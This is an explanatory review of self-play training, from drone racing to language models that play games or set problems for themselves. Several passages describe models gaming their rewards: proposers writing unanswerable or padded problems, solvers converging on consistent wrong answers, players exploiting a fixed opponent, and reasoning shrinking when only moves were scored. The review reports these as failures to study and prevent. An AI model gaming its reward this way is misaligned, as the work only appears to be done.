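In 64,000 simulated races, the league-trained policies completed more of the course than policies trained only against their own history, which completed about 80%. They also lapped faster, averaging 4.96 seconds compared with 5.06. Some test opponents came from the same kinds of training as the league, which probably favoured the league-trained policies. Policies trained alone crashed most often but also took the largest share of first places, so the league is the better choice only if finishing matters as well as winning.

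The policy then flew real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table counts each drone's flight separately, so the four races with three autonomous drones produced 12 results for the policy.

| Race | Pilot | Flights | Average share of race completed | Fastest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Policy | 13 | 100% | 16.07 s |
| Alone | Schaepper | 10 | 100% | 17.11 s |
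| One against one | Policy | 5 | 100% | 16.28 s |
| One against one | Schaepper | 5 | 53% | 17.09 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Policy | 12 | 92% | 16.64 s |
| Three drones against Schaepper | Schaepper | 4 | 58% | 25.78 s |

The human pilot finished ahead of an autonomous drone only once, when two of the autonomous drones collided and he came second. Geles and colleagues attribute his crashes to the risks he took while trying to catch up. That is plausible, since he never crashed when flying alone, but nine races against one person are not enough to show how the policy would behave around people in general.

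The paper attributes the drones' safe flying to self-play without explicit safety constraints. The drones learned how to avoid one another through competition, but their reward also included a proximity term that the designers could adjust to shift the balance between speed and safety.

In races between four autonomous drones, the policy flew about as safely in reality as in simulation, completing about 90% of the course in both. It may have been slower in reality. The fastest real four-drone finish works out at 5.6 seconds per lap, compared with a simulated average of 4.96 seconds, though the two figures may differ in how they include the start. To prepare the policy for real flight, the researchers added sensor noise, varied the drones' physical properties and simulated the air that each drone pushes down onto those below it.

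The real drones also relied on a motion-capture system, which would not be available outdoors. It used cameras around the room to track the drones and gave each one the positions and speeds of all its rivals, while Schaepper had only the video from his own drone. With an onboard camera instead, the policy would lose track of any rival outside the camera's view.

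## Does playing games against itself improve a language model's reasoning?

Wrestling, driving and racing policies train on something close to the task their designers care about. Researchers who train language models on games usually hope for more distant transfer, where playing tic-tac-toe or poker against itself makes a model better at mathematics and science questions.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the game has to be played in text. At each turn, a program gives the model a description of the state of the game and of which player it is. The model writes out some reasoning and then a move in a fixed format. The program reads the move, updates the game and prompts the same model as the other player. When the game ends, the usual update applies to everything each player wrote, including the reasoning. Nobody grades the reasoning itself,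 so it should improve only if better reasoning tends to win.

### Adversarial Taboo

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly, but the attacker can't say it first. The defender wins by working out the word and announcing it, but loses if the guess is wrong. If the players reach the turn limit, the game is a draw. A program can decide the result by searching the defender's messages for the word. The secret words came from a list of the 50,000 most common English words, so the conversations covered many topics.

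Open models of the time, such as LLaMA-2-7B, could not reliably follow the rules, so Cheng and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the winning side in games that GPT-4 had played against itself. In each of three subsequent rounds of self-play, the model played a large batch of games against a copy of itself and learned from the winners' moves. They left out the losers' moves because penalising them made training unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. They also mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples and used hand-written rules to divide each game's result into rewards for single turns.

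LLaMA-2-7B's geometric mean score on eight benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after the third round of self-play. A control that combined imitation with more instruction data, but no self-play, reached 51.2, so self-play accounts for about 1.4 of the 3.4 points. Self-play on two cooperative word games, 20 Questions and Guess My City, left the model slightly worse than the original, at 47.8 and 48.8. That may mean competition matters, but Guess My City also covers far fewer topics than the competitive game's list of 50,000 words.

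### Three games and six baselines

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, removed the imitation stage and the rewards for single turns. Their models learned only from results, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the newest version always played both sides. They chose three simple games:

- tic-tac-toe
- Kuhn poker, in which each player holds one of three cards and can bet, call or fold
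- Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, each of which is worth a different amount to each player

Using one model for both players causes a problem when one side has an advantage. By the end of training, the first player was winning 62.4% of games, for an average result of about +0.25, while the second player averaged −0.25. Training programs normally subtract the average result, but this doesn't help if the average covers both players, because that average is always zero in a zero-sum game. Training would mostly reinforce whatever the model wrote as the first player and discourage whatever it wrote as the second.

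Liu and colleagues instead kept a separate running average, or baseline, for each game $G$ and role $p$, six in all. They call this role-conditioned advantage estimation:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

Here $R_p$ is the player's result and $A_{G,p}$ is the number that scales the update. With $\alpha$ set to 0.95, each new game contributes 5% of the average. If the first player's baseline is 0.25, a win counts as roughly 0.75 and a loss as −1.25. For the second player, a win counts as 1.25 and a loss as −0.75. A win from the harder side now counts for more, and the signal for each role averages zero.

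Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per turn to almost nothing within 100 to 200 rounds of updates, and it began to answer with just a move, such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at about the same time. The reward did not prevent this because the game program reads only the move, and a player can bet or fold sensibly without explaining why. With the baselines, the reasoning settled at 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

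### Results by model

The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. The imitation models learned from 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. None of the training games contained benchmark problems.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
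| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, trained to continue text but given little or no training in following instructions. The Llama model has had that training, and the last model learned to reason from the outputs of a much larger one.

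Three runs of the smallest model with different random seeds averaged 44.5%, with a spread of about half a point, so its gain was not luck. More imitation would not have closed the gap either, because the imitation score stayed at 39.7% when Liu and colleagues doubled the number of expert games.

They argue that the three games develop complementary skills, but their results give this only limited support. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games. Tic-tac-toe alone gave 41.3% and negotiation alone gave 40.0%. Tic-tac-toe and poker together also gave 41.3%, less than poker alone.

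### Opponents that do not improve

To test whether the opponent also needs to learn, Liu and colleagues trained the same small model at Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. Its benchmark average fell from 34.0% to 33.4% after training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and to 29.6% after training against Mistral-Small-3, while self-play at the same game raised it to 43.4%. Training against an opponent that made random moves collapsed.

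The model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0% after 16 rounds of updates to 37.5% after 128 and 62.5% after 384, but its benchmark scores did not improve. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had found weaknesses in a fixed opponent instead of learning to reason. The early defeats may also have slowed its learning. If a player always loses, the baseline its rewards are compared with soon falls to −1, and it learns nothing from another loss.

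In self-play, by contrast, the model played against the version of itself from 16 updates earlier and won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games at the same three stages. The rate stays near half because the opponent improves almost as fast as the learner. Small advantages can still add up. If strength were purely transitive, a model that won 51.5% of games against each predecessor would beat the original about 81% of the time after 24 such steps.

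Against an outside opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model's average win rate in the three training games rose from 18% to 47%. This is better evidence of progress than the even record, which a model that was only cycling through strategies could also have.

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, compared opponents more systematically. Their method, SCO-PAL, starts with Qwen2-7B-Instruct playing each of six games, including Connect Four, Nim and Liar's Dice, 1,000 times. It then estimates the value of a move in a given position as the share of games the player won after making that move there. SCO-PAL first trains the model to imitate moves with a value above one half, then to prefer those moves to the rest.

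The opponents were a random player, the model itself and a search program at six strengths. Before training, the model won 57% of games against the random player, about half against itself, and between 35% and 5% against the search program. Self-play produced the most varied moves, the most even mix of good and bad moves, and the strongest player. This fits the earlier argument that a player learns most from an evenly matched opponent. The researchers also duplicated examples from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play. This made the player worse, but duplicated examples are not equivalent to new ones.

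After self-play, the model's average win rate against four test opponents was 50.1%, up from 32.2%, with draws counted as half a win. Training on whole winning games gave 43.5%, and the Adversarial Taboo method, applied to the same games, gave 41.7%. The self-play model won 54.8% against GPT-4 but only 10.6% against the strongest search program. In Kuhn poker, its win rate against random play fell from 39% to 35%. A third round of training against its earlier versions also made the model slightly weaker, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

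### When every game ends the same way

The result can become predictable even when the opponents are equally strong. Two copies of a negotiator may learn to let every negotiation run out of time, or the second player may always win. The baseline for each role then matches the result exactly, so every surprise is zero and learning stops.

In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this problem in games with free conversation, which have far more possible moves than tic-tac-toe. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on negotiation, the games became longer and the training reward rose, but its win rate against Gemini-2.0 fell.

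Their remedy, dual-scale evolutionary policy training (DEPT), keeps two running averages of each role's results. A fast one gives the latest result a weight of 50%, and a slow one gives it 5%. If the two agree, results have stopped changing. That could also happen to a healthy player, so the method measures how varied recent results are as well. Let $H$ be their entropy, scaled so that it is 1 when wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 when every game ends the same way. The strength of the intervention is

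$$\lambda = \big(1-\tanh|b^{\text{fast}}-b^{\text{slow}}|\big)\sqrt{1-H}$$

and the baseline becomes $(1-\lambda)\,b^{\text{slow}} + \lambda V$. For the most common result, $V$ is the highest value that the fast average has ever reached. For every other result, it is the lowest. Common results therefore have to meet a higher standard than rare ones.

Suppose 95% of games are draws, wins and losses split the rest evenly, both averages are zero, and the fast average has ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Then $H$ is about 0.21 and $\lambda$ is about 0.89. Under the ordinary baseline, a draw counts as 0, a win as 1 and a loss as −1. With the intervention, a draw counts as −0.44, a win as 1.44 and a loss as −0.56. Drawing, which had no effect on training before, is now almost as bad as losing, so training pushes the model to try something else.

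The table gives the average win rates of players trained from Qwen3-4B-Base against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models. Don't Say It is like Taboo, except that both players have a secret word. In Two Dollar, the players bargain over how to split a sum of money.

| Training method | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| SPIRAL | 45.9% | 16.8% | 27.7% |
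| DEPT | 56.7% | 32.4% | 34.1% |

DEPT's advantage was smaller when the negotiation game used randomised values for the goods. The DEPT player won 15.4% of games and the SPIRAL player won 12.6%, so much of what DEPT added at this model size was specific to the original game. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base did better on this test, winning 17.1% of games with DEPT compared with 6.5% with SPIRAL.

### New skills or old ones?

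A base model's benchmark score can rise without the model learning any mathematics. The model may be able to solve a problem but wander off the subject or fail to put the answer where the marking program looks for it, and training on games could correct this. In *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), whose training builds on SPIRAL, the published prompts for games and for mathematics both include instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

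Several of SPIRAL's results suggest that part of the improvement was of this kind. At the start of training, games lasted 1.7 moves on average. A complete game of tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves and a hand of Kuhn poker at least two, so many games presumably ended because the model made an illegal or unreadable move. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained model did worse at tic-tac-toe and poker than a program that moved at random. In Pig, a dice game not used in training, it won 0.2% of games. After self-play on any one of the three training games, it won at least 97%, but so did the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the model, which had not trained on these games.

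Models with more previous training gained less, which supports the same conclusion. The Llama model started below every base model in the table and still gained only 2.0 points, so lack of room for improvement doesn't explain its small gain. However, it belongs to a different family from the Qwen models, and the two families may respond differently to this training. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues report a gain of nearly two points, but their scores for the individual benchmarks average 74.3% before training and 75.3% after. SCO-PAL also began with an instruction-tuned model, and its training seems to have had little effect outside games, with accuracy at 70.54% before and 70.65% after.

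SPIRAL also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 mathematics problems with known answers, which raised its average score to 46.0%. Adding self-play before this training raised the final score by only 0.5 points, and adding it afterward raised it by 2.1. Self-play alone had raised the score by 10.5 points, so the two kinds of training probably bring out many of the same abilities.

But answer format cannot explain all of the improvement. The models that played fixed opponents practised the same game and way of answering, yet their average scores did not improve. Self-play also slightly improved the distilled reasoning model, which could already write long solutions, while imitating expert games made it worse. The skills learned in self-play carried over to harder versions of the games, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board and poker with five cards. In these versions, the self-play model won 36%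 of games against Gemini, compared with 18% for the imitation model and 11% for the untrained one.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model used the same reasoning patterns in poker and mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model analysed a problem case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The similar rates of case analysis are weak evidence that poker taught the model this technique, because it is standard in mathematics anyway. SPIRAL does not include a run that rewards legal, readable moves regardless of who wins. Such a run would separate the effect of format from the effect of competition more directly.

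### Later runs and a different reward

Two later groups reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base to compare it with their own methods, and both found smaller gains on the same eight benchmarks.

| Run | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues | 34.0% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| SPIRAL, Feng and colleagues | 33.1% | 37.5% | 4.4 |
| SPIRAL, Wang and colleagues | 31.1% | 34.7% | 3.7 |
| STRATAGEM, Feng and colleagues | 33.1% | 43.3% | 10.3 |
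| DEPT, Wang and colleagues | 31.1% | 38.7% | 7.6 |

Neither rerun replicated the original exactly. Feng and colleagues used the official code and the same three games, but each run took about 30 hours of GPU time, compared with about 200 hours on faster GPUs in the original. Wang and colleagues used a partly different set of games. Both groups also had more reason to tune their own methods than SPIRAL. Still, both reruns found a gain of about four points, so it is risky to treat ten points as the normal effect. In Feng and colleagues' rerun, half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, while the score on another, AMC 2023, fell from 50% to 45%.

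In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on both cooperative and competitive games, judging each turn separately, and then tested whether its skills transferred to systems where several models work on a problem together. They report improvements of up to 28.7% in games it wasn't trained on, up to 10.0% on the AIME mathematics contest, and 3.5% on average across all the reasoning benchmarks. The average is a better guide to what to expect than the largest gains. Wang and colleagues also ran MARS, which appears to be an earlier version of this method. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 31.1% to 35.6%, slightly more than SPIRAL did.

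Feng and colleagues blame the limited transfer on the reward. A poker player can win because it remembers that a king beats a queen, or because it lists the possible cases and calculates the expected value of each action. Only the second habit is useful in mathematics, but a reward for winning reinforces both equally. STRATAGEM therefore has GPT-4 read the games and changes the size of the update to

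$$A = A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

where $A_{\text{game}}$ is SPIRAL's update. The score $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The score $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. A win based entirely on card-specific rules has $\varphi = 0$, so the victory itself earns nothing.

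The scores in the table fit this argument. Without $\psi$, the average was 40.8%, so both parts seem to help. But some of the headline improvements rest on very few problems. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, which means four correct answers instead of one on a contest of 30 problems. Five people who rated the reasoning for Feng and colleagues found it more abstract than SPIRAL's, but the new reward is given partly for abstraction.

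The experiment does not establish that SPIRAL's models relied on shortcuts. GPT-4 is a much stronger model, and its scores contain information about good reasoning that the result of a poker game does not. That information could explain the gain even if the original model had learned few bad habits. STRATAGEM also loses some of self-play's appeal, because people have to write a scoring guide for good reasoning and another model has to apply it.

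## Can a model improve by setting problems for itself?

Playing tic-tac-toe or poker trains mathematical reasoning only indirectly, if at all. A model could practise mathematics or programming directly if it had a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty. In asymmetric self-play, a proposer supplies these problems to a solver, and often one model plays both roles. Designers still have to choose the proposer's reward and find a way to check that its problems are sound.

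### Alice and Bob

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) developed this game for agents in simple simulated worlds. One agent has two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while, for example by walking through a maze and switching on a light, and then hands control to Bob. Bob must either undo what she did or, if the world can be reset, start where she started and reach the same final state. Because Alice sets each task by doing it herself, every task in a resettable world is known to be possible.

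If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A)$$

where $\gamma$ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the steps left in the episode. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and an episode lasts at most 80 steps. If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob needs 25, she earns 15. If Bob fails at a 10-step task, she earns 60, but if he fails at a 30-step task, she earns only 20. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, which is also likely to be one he can learn next.

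Sukhbaatar and colleagues also worked out that, at equilibrium, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. If he were slower than Alice on a task she sets, he could gain by taking a faster route, so Alice must be earning nothing. If he were slow on a task she never sets, she could gain by setting it. The argument assumes a finite world without randomness, starting points that cover all of it, and a policy with a separate table entry for every pair of states, so it gives no guarantee for neural networks.

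In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never saw long trips. A trained Alice set longer and longer trips, and Bob eventually did as well as an agent with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, practice with Alice also helped the agent learn to find a flag much sooner. However, the researchers counted only the episodes with the flag and left out the games with Alice, so the result shows that the agent needed less rewarded practice but doesn't show that it needed less computing overall.

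### From mazes to Python programs

A language model can easily write a question that has no answer, or one that it answers wrongly itself. Absolute Zero, a method published in 2025, avoids this by using short Python programs as problems. In its main implementation, which Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) analysed in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, one model proposes and solves three types of problem:

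- predict a program's output from its input
- find an input that produces a given output
- write a program that fits given examples of inputs and outputs

The verifier is a Python interpreter. It runs the proposed program to get the correct answer, so the proposer doesn't need to supply one, and then checks the solver's attempts. The solver receives a reward for correct answers. The proposer receives one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if every attempt fails.

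R-Zero, also from 2025, writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, which an interpreter can't check. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Zero's workaround. Two copies of a model take turns training, one as proposer and one as solver. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label it trains to match. If $s$ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer earns $\min(s, 1-s)$, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.

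R-Zero therefore checks whether the solver's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and the other three are correct, training pushes the solver towards the wrong answer, and the proposer receives a reward of 0.375, close to the maximum of 0.5. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on self-play with language models and found it concentrated in fields where answers can be verified.

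### How hard should the problems be?

The proposer's reward determines which problems it tries to write. The table compares Absolute Zero's reward with one that Chae and colleagues tested, $1 - 2\lvert p - 0.5\rvert$, where $p$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The second reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

| Successes in 8 attempts | One minus the success rate | Reward that peaks at 50% |
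|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's rule gives its highest possible score to a problem solved once in eight attempts, so it encourages problems that the solver can barely do. The other rule gives the same problem only a quarter of its maximum score and encourages problems that the solver gets right about half the time. R-Zero's formula has the same shape as this second rule, with scores half as large, but it measures agreement instead of correctness.

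Absolute Zero's rule is less extreme in practice than it looks, because a very hard problem often produces no successes at all. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, all eight attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, so the proposer's expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

The proposer's expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when $p$ is about 26%. At a true success rate of one in eight, it is only 0.53, because about a third of the time every attempt fails and the proposer gets nothing. With 64 attempts per problem, the success rate that maximizes the proposer's reward would fall to about 6%. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the problems become.

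When Chae and colleagues used the reward that peaks at 50% in Absolute Zero, final validation accuracy fell by 2%, although the earlier argument about variance suggests that this reward should teach the solver more. They conclude that R-Zero, which succeeded with a similar reward, must owe its success to its other parts. One small difference doesn't show that the reward peaking at 50% is worse, but the choice between these two rewards doesn't seem to matter much.

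### Search questions and software bugs

Checking is harder when the solver has to use a search engine, because there is no program to run. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the proposer an answer, such as a person's name. The proposer searches for facts about it and writes a question that should lead to it. The solver then runs its own searches to answer the question. A language model judges whether the solver's answer matches the original, and the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate.

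The obvious way for the proposer to cheat is to write a question that doesn't lead to the answer, because the solver would then always fail. Before using a question, the program gives the solver all the documents that the proposer found and asks for the answer without any searching. It discards the question if the solver gets it wrong. The program also adds four unrelated documents to the test. Without these, a proposer that had found five biographies could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" This would pass the test because it is easy to answer from those five documents alone, even though nobody could answer it by searching the whole web.

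The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| Search-R1-7B, already trained to search | 53.9% | 55.7% |

As with SPIRAL, the base model gained the most, and models with more relevant training gained less. Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one role frozen. Training only the solver raised the model's average score to 44.2%, and training only the proposer raised it to 41.7%. With a frozen proposer, the solver soon earned about 90% of the available reward, and its scores on two benchmarks rose and then fell.

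Nearly all of the eight-point gain depended on the document check, which removed bad questions. Without it, the same model averaged 49.5% on the three simpler benchmarks and 36.7% on the four that require several linked facts. Its overall average was 42.2%, less than one point above the untrained model. The answers come from public training sets, so existing datasets still determine what the questions are about, although Lu and colleagues describe the method as needing no supervision.

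In Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), which researchers at Meta published in 2025, one model plants bugs in real software projects and learns to repair them. Tests are the verifier, because they fail while the bug is present and pass once it is fixed. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair tasks from open-source projects, is a common benchmark for this skill, but its scores are hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

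*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer write entire environments as Python programs, including the rules, the reward and the check. The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is the solver's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. If the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts without the hint and six of eight with it, the proposer's reward is 0.625. The reward is zero if the task is impossible or the solver can already do it, because the hint doesn't help in either case. The formula would also reward a game of guessing a random password if the hint gave the password away, so the environments still need other checks. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best method that used a fixed set of environments.

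### Valid problems that teach nothing

A correct verifier does not guarantee useful problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler can check every proof. They started with 3,323 problems and a model with 7 billion parameters. For each problem that the solver had never solved, the proposer wrote a simpler related one. The solver then tried both problems eight times.

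The proposer's reward was a difficulty score multiplied by a score from the Guide, a third copy of the model that rated the new problem's relevance and clarity. The difficulty score was one minus the solver's success rate, but zero if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% of the batch.

Without the Guide, the proposer began to write long statements whose parts were joined by "or". These made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times its normal length. Such problems could be valid and fairly hard to prove, so they scored well on difficulty. The solver received more problems it could learn from than it did with the Guide, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

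Bailey and colleagues compared the methods by fitting a curve to the share of original problems solved so far and estimating where it would level off. They estimated 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a gap only slightly larger than the 1.1% below which they advise caution. A proposer that had neither the Guide nor an unsolved problem to work from did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems. Most of the benefit therefore came from basing each new problem on an unsolved one, and the Guide added a little more.

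Freezing the proposer kept it from drifting, but the solver soon learned the kinds of problem the proposer could write. This version did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than the version with a trained proposer and no Guide.

The solver can also cause training to stall. With a common learning rule called CISPO, its answers became nearly identical across attempts. It then solved most problems either every time or never, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct solutions to problems that it solved at most half the time.

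The Guide requires some of the manual work that self-play was supposed to remove. During a long test run, the researchers repeatedly read the generated problems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to give problems with those flaws lower scores. They also expect that a frozen Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful practice problems will change as the solver improves.

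### Keeping broken problems out

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the filter on problems matters more than the reward. Their proposer wrote Python programs, and the solver predicted the printed output. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked both times and gave the same output. Without the filter, any program that the system could read went into the training pool.

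They varied the solver's and proposer's rewards separately. The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 attempts. The proposer always earned one minus the solver's success rate, with success measured against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, where every valid program gives exactly one whole number. The table gives final accuracy in both languages.

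| Filter | Proposer's standard | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
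| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

In Python, the model learned with the filter in place, even when its reward never used the true output. Removing the filter cut accuracy to almost zero under every reward. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. A solver rewarded for the true output failed instead because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, which left it nothing reliable to learn from.

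The toy language is an exception because it can't produce ambiguous programs. Without the filter, a solver rewarded for the true output stayed close to its starting accuracy, while solvers rewarded for agreement still got much worse. So the claim that filtering matters more than the reward applies mainly when the proposer can write broken or ambiguous problems.

Pu and colleagues also let some of the rejected programs through, in runs that rewarded agreement and treated the proposer's claimed output as correct. Accuracy on the training task was 67.4% with a strict filter, 66.8% when 5% of bad programs got through and 65.1% at 20%, but it collapsed to 0.4% at 40%. The collapse wasn't visible on a broader mix of test problems, where accuracy was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level. There was an earlier sign of trouble in the training data, where the gap between the solver's agreement and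 its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 even with 5% of bad programs admitted.

In another run, the filter was strict for the first 150 steps and then let 5% through. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the filter stayed strict. Pu and colleagues conclude that relaxing the filter is harmful even after the model has stabilised. But letting 5% through from the start had barely reduced accuracy, so part of this drop may be variation between runs.

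A strict filter prevents collapse, but it can't make the proposer produce novel problems. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps. It then learned more slowly, mostly by replaying old problems, until it stopped improving at step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool.

### The same problem in new words

R-Zero penalises repetition, but Li and colleagues found two gaps in its penalty. It compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can reuse ideas from earlier batches. It also compares their wording, so a question about the legs of chickens and rabbits looks different from one about the wheels of different vehicles, even if the same equations solve both.

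Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% over R-Zero's training, while the penalty for repetition fell. Meanwhile, a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.6% to 49.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds, then dropped to 42.9% after five.

The R-Diverse method compares questions by how one would solve them. A code-writing model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model converts that program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists. The proposer loses reward if a question is too similar to any one earlier question or to the whole collection on average. About 30% of the solver's training data comes from earlier rounds, to reduce forgetting.

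After five rounds, R-Diverse reached 52.6%, but GPT-4o still judged 53% of its questions to be repeats, down from 59%. R-Diverse reached 49.6% without the penalty and the replay of old questions, and 50.5% when it compared questions by their wording instead of their solutions. The penalty and replay together therefore seem to matter slightly more than comparing solutions.

Other models trained on their own answers show a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 45.3% to 50.6% over three rounds of training on its own labels, and that further rounds helped little or not at all. They suspect that errors in the labels accumulate. Such errors could also contribute to R-Zero's decline, because R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer as the label. But R-Diverse uses the same kind of label and kept improving for five rounds, so wrong labels alone don't explain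 why R-Zero got worse so soon.

These failures need different remedies. Running a program twice won't reveal that it repeats an earlier problem, and a model penalized for repetition can still pose questions that have no answer. The long Lean statements would pass a test for valid problems and might also look new.

### A population of proposers and solvers

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single model with a population of four proposers and four solvers to try to prevent stalling. They were trained on the Python problems from Absolute Zero. To save memory, all eight shared one frozen model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training could change.

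One round of training works as follows.

1. The program matches each proposer with a solver of similar rating, using a form of AlphaStar's prioritised sampling.
2. The proposer writes a batch of problems, and the interpreter rejects any that fail to run or give inconsistent results.
3. The solver attempts each valid problem eight times. It earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in an unreadable format.
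4. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate, 0 if every attempt fails and −1 for an invalid problem.
5. Every ten rounds, the program replaces the lowest-rated quarter of each group with altered copies or mixtures of the best adapters.

The researchers compared this with a single adapter that played both roles. The single adapter soon solved nearly everything it proposed, and its programs became shorter and simpler. By round 100, some only multiplied a number by three. In the population, the solvers' success rate rose and fell as the proposers and solvers took turns getting ahead, and the programs grew more complex. The population therefore earned less reward during training but did better on the tests.

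| Benchmark | Single adapter | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.3% | 27.0% |
| MATH-500 | 59.4% | 69.8% |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 19.1% | 27.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.3% | 33.9% |

The population has a large advantage on LiveCodeBench and the mathematics tests and a small one on the two easier code tests. But each adapter in the comparison gets the same amount of training, so the population gets far more in total. Training took only 1.31 times as long because the adapters share most of their computation.

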